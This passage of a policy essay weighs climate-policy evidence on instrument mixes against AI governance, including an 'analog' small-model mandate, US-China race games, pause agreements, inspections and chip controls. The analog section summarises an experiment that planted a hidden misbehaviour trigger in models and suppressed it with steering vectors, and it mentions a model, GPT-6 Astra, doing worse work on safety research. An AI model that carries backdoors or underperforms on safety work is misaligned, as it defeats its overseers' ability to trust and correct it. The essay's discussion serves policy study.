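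Matching by date is also weaker evidence than it looks. If governments had spread 1,500 policies evenly over 41 countries, four sectors and 25 years, each sector of each country would have had a new policy about every three years. A window of two years on either side of a break would then contain nearly two policies on average, even if none of them had any effect. So the 70% figure is weak evidence by itself. The difference in size between breaks with one policy and breaks with several is better evidence, although governments that adopt many policies at once are probably also more determined to enforce them.

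The method also starts from successes, so it leaves out mixes that achieved nothing, and nobody can use its results to calculate how often mixes work. It also measures only each country's own emissions. When Britain burned less coal, it freed emissions allowances for the rest of Europe, and a break in British emissions would look the same whether or not anyone else used them.

The experts quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to analysis of 1,500 climate policies* mostly praised the study but thought it missed slow changes. Michael Grubb of University College London said that it left out thousands of smaller efforts whose effects build up. Bob Ward of the London School of Economics objected that it did not credit Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, which set the long-term targets behind later policies but caused no sudden drop in emissions.

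Arvanitopoulos, Bulian and colleagues (2026), in *Climate policy portfolios that accelerate emission reductions*, studied gradual changes instead. They compared the whole stock of 3,917 policies in 43 countries with the fall in emissions per unit of economic output. They credit climate policy with avoiding 27.5 billion tonnes of emissions from 2000 to 2022, at least 15 times as much as Stechemesser and colleagues found. National targets and dedicated climate ministries were associated with faster reductions, which supports Ward's point.

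Countries that specialised in one type of instrument also did better than those with a bit of everything. Estonia relied heavily on taxes and subsidies and Israel on regulation, and both cut their emissions intensity a lot, while Indonesia spread its efforts and achieved little. This seems to conflict with the praise for mixes, though a country can combine ten instruments and still specialise if most of them are taxes. The study's method is also weaker at separating cause from effect, as Arvanitopoulos and colleagues concede. A third international study, of 40 countries over 32 years, favoured combining carbon prices, fuel taxes and public investment, according to LMU's *Climate action* (2026). On balance, the climate evidence supports combining instruments when one of them puts a price on the harm, but not adding instruments for their own sake.

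### What carries over to AI

A ceiling on AI risk can produce something similar to the waterbed effect, because it limits total risk as a carbon cap limits total emissions. If the government pays for safety research, companies can use the improvement to develop AI faster until they reach the ceiling again.

Suppose the ceiling is 4 units of danger a year and each step in capability creates 2 units, so companies take two steps a year. Government grants then halve the danger of each step. The table shows the effect of the grants under three rules.

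| Rule on companies | Steps a year after the grants | Danger a year after the grants |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on danger, fixed at 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Speed limit, fixed at 2 steps | 2 | 2 |
| Ceiling that falls by half the improvement | 3 | 3 |

The same grants increase only speed under the first rule and only safety under the second. The third works like the EU's reserve, because it cancels part of the room that the grants create. A government that thinks 4 units is safe enough may be happy to take the benefit as speed. But a minister who funds safety research to reduce danger will not achieve that under a fixed ceiling. Safety gains can also lead to more speed without a ceiling. In Gan's model, labs raced faster when a rule made their AI models safer.

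The lesson about prices from climate policy is harder to apply to AI. Subsidies and standards worked better alongside a tax because the tax discouraged people from using more energy as it became cleaner or cheaper. AI companies pay no comparable charge for the risks they create. Liability for harm comes closest, but companies can't cover the damages from the worst disasters and courts act years later, so we can only guess whether it would play the same role.

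Good measurements of AI policy are scarce, especially for combinations of instruments. Liu and colleagues' study of inventors didn't test combinations, the Wilson Center checked what agencies had done but not what those actions achieved, and Gan, Tsoy, and Jensen and colleagues used theoretical models. None of them measured the joint effect of two AI instruments in practice, and there would be little data for doing so today because most of the restrictions are less than two years old.

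### Small copies of large models

Some people hope to avoid the problem of combining instruments by using a single one that serves both safety and innovation. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose in *Position*, a paper from the AI company Martian, that any lab that releases a frontier model should also have to release a small "analog" with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters. The lab would train the analog on the same data and then teach it to imitate the large model, a process called distillation. Within one to three months of the main release, anyone could download the analog, with documentation, under an open licence.

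Outside researchers could then study the analog and develop safety methods that the lab could apply to the large model. Startups and universities would get a useful model to build on. In Tinbergen's terms, the mandate would have a positive effect on both goals, so they would no longer conflict.

The proposal depends on safety methods carrying over from small models to large ones. Upadhyay and colleagues mainly cite two experiments with *steering vectors*, which are adjustments to a model's internal signals that change its behaviour. In the first, led by a co-author of the proposal, researchers planted a hidden trigger that made models misbehave almost every time. They found a vector that suppressed the trigger in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, then translated it for models with 1.5 and 3 billion, where the trigger then worked less than 5% of the time. In the second, vectors from models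 with 1 and 3 billion parameters worked about as well in a model with 8 billion as vectors made for that model.

These results are encouraging, but the larger model was never more than about eight times the size of the smaller one. Under the mandate, the frontier model would be 20 to 200 times as large as its analog. Distillation might make the two more alike than the separately trained models in these experiments, but it might also fail to pass on the behaviour that matters most. GPT-6 Astra's tendency to do worse work on safety research was almost absent from the previous model, and a copy a hundredth of the size might not have it either. Upadhyay and colleagues admit that some behaviour may appear only in the largest models and that research on transfer is at an early stage.

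They also overstate one piece of evidence, writing that GPT-4 recovered over 90% of its normal performance when trained on a much smaller model's answers. The OpenAI researchers who ran that experiment in 2023 reported a considerably weaker result, with GPT-4 typically performing between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

The cost looks small. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate $92,759 for an analog with 8 billion parameters, about 0.1% of what a frontier model cost to train, or 0.2% including staff costs. This estimate is probably too low. If a lab used all the same training data, the cost would grow roughly in proportion to the model's size, which implies 0.5% to 5% of the original training cost. Even 5% is small compared with the cost of a year's delay.

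Competitiveness is a bigger problem. A rival country's companies could download every analog and learn from it, so the mandate might speed up AI development everywhere without giving the country that imposed it any lead. Upadhyay and colleagues try to limit this mainly through limits on size, a security review and the delay of up to three months. They also point out that Meta's open Llama models led to more than 60 safety studies without hurting its sales of model access. But Meta earns its money from advertising, so it had much less to lose than OpenAI or Anthropic.

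The mandate could also conflict with other safety rules. Anthropic can block dangerous requests to Fable 5 because the model runs on computers that Anthropic controls, but people who download a model can remove its filters. A small copy of a model that is good at hacking would be much weaker than the original, but a government that restricted the original and required the copy would partly undermine its own restriction. Upadhyay and colleagues also warn that legislators who pass an analog mandate may feel that they have dealt with AI safety. The researchers sensibly present the mandate as an addition to other rules.

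### Evidence that would settle the question

To learn whether two instruments reinforce or cancel each other, a government needs to compare results with neither instrument, with each one alone, and with both. In safety research, a public funder could use a lottery to give teams extra compute, access to a frontier model, both or neither, and have judges grade the results without knowing what each team had received. If the average scores were 50 with neither, 56 with compute, 54 with access and 57 with both, the instruments would conflict weakly, because together they would add 7 points, while their separate gains add up to 10.

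A trial of how instruments interact needs many teams, because measuring an interaction as precisely as the effect of one instrument takes four times as many. Britain's Alignment Project funded about 60 teams. With that number, the interaction would have to be about as large as the typical spread between teams' scores before anyone could be confident that it was real.

With only five or six frontier labs, governments cannot test policies by assigning them at random. But they could require each lab to report every month how it divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers, starting well before a new rule or grant takes effect. If labs classified their work honestly, the reports would show within months whether a lab had cut its own safety work when public money arrived or sped up capability research after a safety requirement. They would not show whether AI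 had become less dangerous. Climate researchers can look for abrupt changes in decades of emissions data, but no comparable record of danger exists for AI. Evaluators will therefore be able to measure how much safety rules slow labs down long before they can measure how much the rules improve safety.

Testing the analog proposal would be quicker. A lab could train a copy of one of its frontier models with 1% of the parameters and give it to outside researchers, who would develop methods to stop several kinds of bad behaviour. The lab and the researchers would agree on what counts as success, and the lab would then apply the methods to the full model. If they worked on a model a hundred times larger, the main technical doubt about the mandate would be much smaller.

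## What rivalry between states does to national goals

A government can choose the right mix of policy instruments and still miss its competitiveness target, because the outcome also depends on instruments that another government sets.

### Two countries that both want to lead

Suppose two countries each want to lead the other by 2 points of AI capability. If one leads by 2, the other trails by 2 and misses its target by 4. No pair of scores meets both targets. In Tinbergen's terms, the two targets have opposite rows in the matrix that relates instruments to targets, so its rank stays at one however many instruments the governments add.

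Two governments that each want to lead the other by 2 points in speed cannot both succeed, but they can do a lot of damage by trying. In the worked example, each unit of compute subsidy raises a country's speed by 2 points and lowers its safety by 1. The home country applies 1 unit and leads by 2. The rival then needs 2 units to lead by 2, the home country responds with 3, and so on. After ten moves, the home subsidy is 9 units and the rival's is 10, safety has fallen by 9 points in the home country and 10 in the rival, and the home government is about to raise its subsidy again.

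Acocella and colleagues treat such conflicts as games between policy-makers and look for an *equilibrium*, a set of policies that no government wants to change while the others keep theirs. If two governments each have enough independent instruments to control a shared target but want different values for it, no equilibrium exists. If only one can control the target, it gets the value it wants, and the other's policies don't affect the target. In the example, a rival that ran out of chips at 2 units would lose, because the home country could go to 3 and stay there. Di Bartolomeo, Acocella and Hughes Hallett extend both findings to governments that adjust their policies over time in *Dynamic Controllability with Overlapping targets*.

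Mundell found the same problem in international trade. One country's surplus is another's deficit, so if every country but one picks its balance of payments, the last must accept what remains. Acocella and colleagues list three ways out. One country can give up its instrument, an international institution can coordinate them all, or a dominant country can do so. Otherwise, the result is economic warfare or worse.

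Real governments also care about what they lose in a race, and this can stop the race. Suppose each government adds up the squares of its misses, as Theil suggested, and counts a loss of safety as heavily as a missing lead. The race then ends when each has applied 4 units of subsidy. Neither leads, and both have lost 4 points of safety. Each government's total is 20 (2² + 4²), compared with 4 if neither had subsidised anything. If both had wanted only to stay level, neither would have started. Adding the safety requirement would let each government restore its own safety, but then nothing in the example would stop the race until one of them ran out of money or chips.

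The United States and China probably don't want exactly opposite things. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, some observers describe China's strategy as "fast follow". China would spend about ten years catching up in chips, accept a gap of one to two years in AI models in the meantime, and rely on its strength in applying AI. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which is the same gap. Both countries might therefore get what they want for some years, though China's tolerance of a temporary gap would not mean it accepts a permanent one.

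### The gap in 2026

Lifland and colleagues estimate that the best American models are about four to eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones. They think China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying them.

The gap in compute is much wider. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to study one of China's largest data centers, in Inner Mongolia. It has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, rising to 141,000 in early 2028. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia.

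Comparing single sites makes China look weaker than it is. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 1,000 Chinese data centres with over 24 gigawatts of capacity, 43% of the 56 gigawatts in the United States, though the count includes ordinary data centres as well as those for AI, and Huawei's chips do less computing per watt.

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, may explain how Chinese companies with so much less compute stay only months behind American ones. In a joint advisory in September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. The agencies say the companies got round American firms' bans on Chinese users through a grey market of proxies and premium subscriptions that whole teams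 shared. They also say Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

The advisory shows that distillation is common, but it is weaker evidence of how much distillation matters. The six companies extracted billions of tokens (pieces of words), whereas DeepSeek trained V3 on about 15 trillion. A stronger model's worked answers are far more useful per token than ordinary web pages, but nobody outside the companies knows how much more. The agencies were also careless with dates, listing Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, although Anthropic did not release it until late September 2025.

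China also restricts AI. Its binding rules mainly cover services open to the public. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025, is voluntary but addresses risks over an AI system's whole life cycle, including training. Leading Chinese scientists such as Andrew Yao and Yi Zeng have warned publicly that advanced AI could threaten human survival.

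### When rivals race and when they hold back

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two rivals would slow down without any government making them. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, at any speed from 0 to 1. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed *g*, which is less than 1. There is no danger while both firms stay within what safety knowledge can handle. Once either firm goes beyond that limit, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can happen at any time, and the risk generally grows as the firm moves further past the limit. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both gain if they advance together.

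Let λ (lambda) stand for the danger of a race that starts at the safe limit.

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace.
- If λ is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1, and the danger, 0.9, lies between them. Two equal firms at the safe limit would each get 0.40 from pacing and 0.34 from racing, so both prefer to pace. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing does slightly worse than if it had raced, and two firms that expect each other to race will both race.

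β measures how much the contest is about relative position. If β rises from 1 to 1.8, the lower threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the upper one stays at 1. Pacing becomes easier to sustain, because two firms that race side by side gain almost nothing, but racing remains just as stable. Over a wider range of dangers, the outcome therefore depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

Fudenberg and Koh's players maximise profits, and they say only, in a footnote, that the results might also apply to the United States and China. Governments differ from firms in ways that could make pacing easier or harder. A disaster would kill a government's citizens as well as end its revenue, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about such losses would find pacing easier. Governments can also sign treaties and send inspectors, which competing firms would struggle to do without legal trouble.

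Secrecy, by contrast, makes pacing harder to sustain. When the danger is moderate, firms in the model keep pacing only if each learns of the other's internal AI models quickly enough. A firm that races unseen for a time L builds a lead of L × (1 − *g*) before its rival can react. Companies sell their models, so a release usually ends the delay, but an army might never release its best model.

### How long a pause between countries could last

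Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a rival country, six months behind the leader, to his model of an 18-month dangerous period. At first, the follower gets 81% of its progress through *diffusion*, meaning what it learns from the leader by distillation, theft or reading. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it needs 12 months to close the six-month gap.

If both countries race, the probability of a catastrophe somewhere is 80%. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, with safety research continuing, lowers it to 29%, and the same pause by both countries lowers it to 27%. The second country's participation matters mainly because it allows a longer pause. The leader would lose its lead if it paused alone for more than 12 months, but a joint 24-month pause lowers the risk to 7%. These figures assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from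 the other, for example by building strong defences. Without that assumption, the risk after a joint 24-month pause is 79%.

Each country would be tempted to cheat on a pause. Gan gives each country a value of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances and the other doesn't respond in time, the first gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If inspectors find the secret project in time, the other country restarts and both get 1.0. A 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to deter cheating, because the expected value of cheating is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no more than the country gets by pausing.

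Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a secret project that starts later needs less time to overtake the frozen leader. It needs 12 months if it starts on the first day, 8.6 if it starts after a year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors then have less time to find it and must search harder, which costs more. With Gan's cost figures, inspections cost more than the pause is worth once a secret project needs less than 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9. Halving the cost keeps an agreement possible until month 31.8, and doubling it rules one out from the start. If both countries also make a verified promise to do equal safety research, an agreement stays possible until month 25.5 instead of 18.9. The international pause in the AI Futures Project's plan would last five years.

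Gan says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control behind these numbers. At the 80% risk in his own scenario, a leader that discovers cheating would rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart is not credible. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement is then possible only until month 10.4. The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, although the original leader still finishes first in his simulation. The conclusion that a treaty needs stricter inspection as compute grows is much more reliable than any of the dates.

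### Holding the rival back

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. In policy-game terms, these controls are meant to leave China without enough instruments to set the gap between the two countries. They widen America's lead without speeding up its AI development. They also need other countries' help, and the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes Japan and the Netherlands as unwilling participants that still resist parts of the rules.

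The controls seem to limit Chinese compute. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips. According to Epoch AI, even if Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Yet Chinese models are only months behind, so the controls have affected compute much more than capability.

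Supporters say that a longer lead also makes AI safer. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a tight race forces both sides to abandon caution. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese companies for customers, says a large lead would help talks with Chinese experts about safety.

In Gan's model, most of this benefit comes from the leader using the extra time to pause for longer. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, gives the leader 1.3 more months and lowers the global risk by 4.8 percentage points. Halving diffusion, a stand-in for better security against copying, gives it 2.9 more months and lowers the risk by 11.2 points. The longer pause accounts for 3.7 of the 4.8 points and 6.9 of the 11.2. A government that regards the lead itself as the goal would not pause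 for longer, so chip controls would lower the risk by only about one point.

### Slowing down alone

Lifland and colleagues think that American companies could slow down for a while even if China did not. Chinese companies would then have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. China might also slow down, and if it came close to overtaking, American companies could speed up again. American labs are not yet secure against foreign spies, so if they raced to very advanced AI, China could steal the models soon afterwards. Slowing down while improving security might even leave the United States with a larger lead.

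This argument depends on how much China copies. Gan's model can't confirm that, because the 81% follows from a six-month gap and a 12-month catch-up time, both of which he took from the same group. The follower would catch up in 7.6 months if diffusion supplied 41% of its progress and its own research the rest, and in six months with no diffusion.

The kind of rule matters even more. The table shows Gan's results when the leader adopts one of the AI Futures Project's options and the follower keeps racing.

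| Rule in the leading country | Global probability of catastrophe | Part from the leader's labs | Part from the follower's labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 67 points | 13 points |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 49 points | 47 points |
| Lag on research models | 87% | 51 points | 36 points |
| Compute floors (5% for capability research, 25% for safety) | 41% | 11 points | 31 points |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 19 points | 10 points |

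The ceiling and the lag make the leader's own models safer but the world more dangerous, because both slow the leader most near the end. The follower then catches up when its models are very capable and its safety research is behind. Lifland and colleagues prefer ceilings partly because ceilings slow AI down late, when they think extra time is most valuable. Slowing down late may be right under a treaty, but in this model it is the worst choice for a country acting alone.

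A foreign rival also rules out the best result from Gan's earlier model of three competing labs, in which a common speed limit cut the risk to 6%. Under that limit, so little compute goes to capability research that the leader would lose its lead after about 13.6 months. The leader has to devote at least 0.85% of its compute to capability research to stay ahead until it finishes. The safest constant share is 2.5%, which gives a global risk of 57%.

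### Replacing a relative goal with a shared one

Two countries that agree to freeze the gap between them no longer have contradictory targets, but they still have to choose among many ways of reaching the agreed gap. Acocella and colleagues therefore expect even governments that agree to need a coordinating institution. Lifland and colleagues estimate that an agreement could gain years or even decades, compared with about a year if the United States acted alone. They also warn that unused chips would build up, so AI could advance extremely fast if the agreement collapsed.

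Governments could prepare without first agreeing to pause. The Institute for Progress wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare verification methods. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests bringing Chinese experts into existing AI safety forums, and argues that joint safety research might succeed even if other initiatives fail. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that several countries together may be able to bind themselves more strongly than one country can alone. It also says that countries would have to solve several technical problems before they could prove to each other how their AI systems behave.

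Chip controls and an agreement to pause could easily interfere with each other. China would probably ask for access to chips in return for a pause, but more chips would let it advance faster if it cheated. In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much inspection. At his baseline inspection cost, an agreement between such countries could never start. If Washington wants to trade chips for restraint, it should probably first find out how much inspections would cost.

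### Evidence that would help to choose

The dispute over whether the United States should slow down alone depends partly on how much Chinese models rely on distillation from American ones, and American companies may soon produce evidence on this. The three agencies advised them to detect suspicious accounts, share information about them and subtly alter the answers they receive. If these measures work and Chinese models then fall further behind on unpublished tests, copying was important, and an American slowdown would slow China too. If the measures work but the gap stays the same, China can advance on its own, and the United States would lose its lead much sooner by pausing alone.

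Comparing the gap between American and Chinese models with the gap in compute would help show whether chip controls work. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. If Chinese models gain on American ones over those two years while distillation becomes harder, a lack of compute was probably holding them back.

The United States could test inspections at home without waiting for China. One team would hide unauthorised training runs in data centres that another team audits, and the government would record how many the auditors found, how quickly and at what cost. By Gan's numbers, the auditors would need to find about a third of the hidden runs within a year at the start of a pause, and within six months once the pause had lasted two years.

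None of these tests would show what either government wants. How each behaves when safety requires a sacrifice is better evidence. China might make its safety guidance binding on its leading labs even if that delayed them, or it might go on regulating mainly products for the public. The United States might go on holding models back before release even after a Chinese company releases an equally good one, or it might stop.
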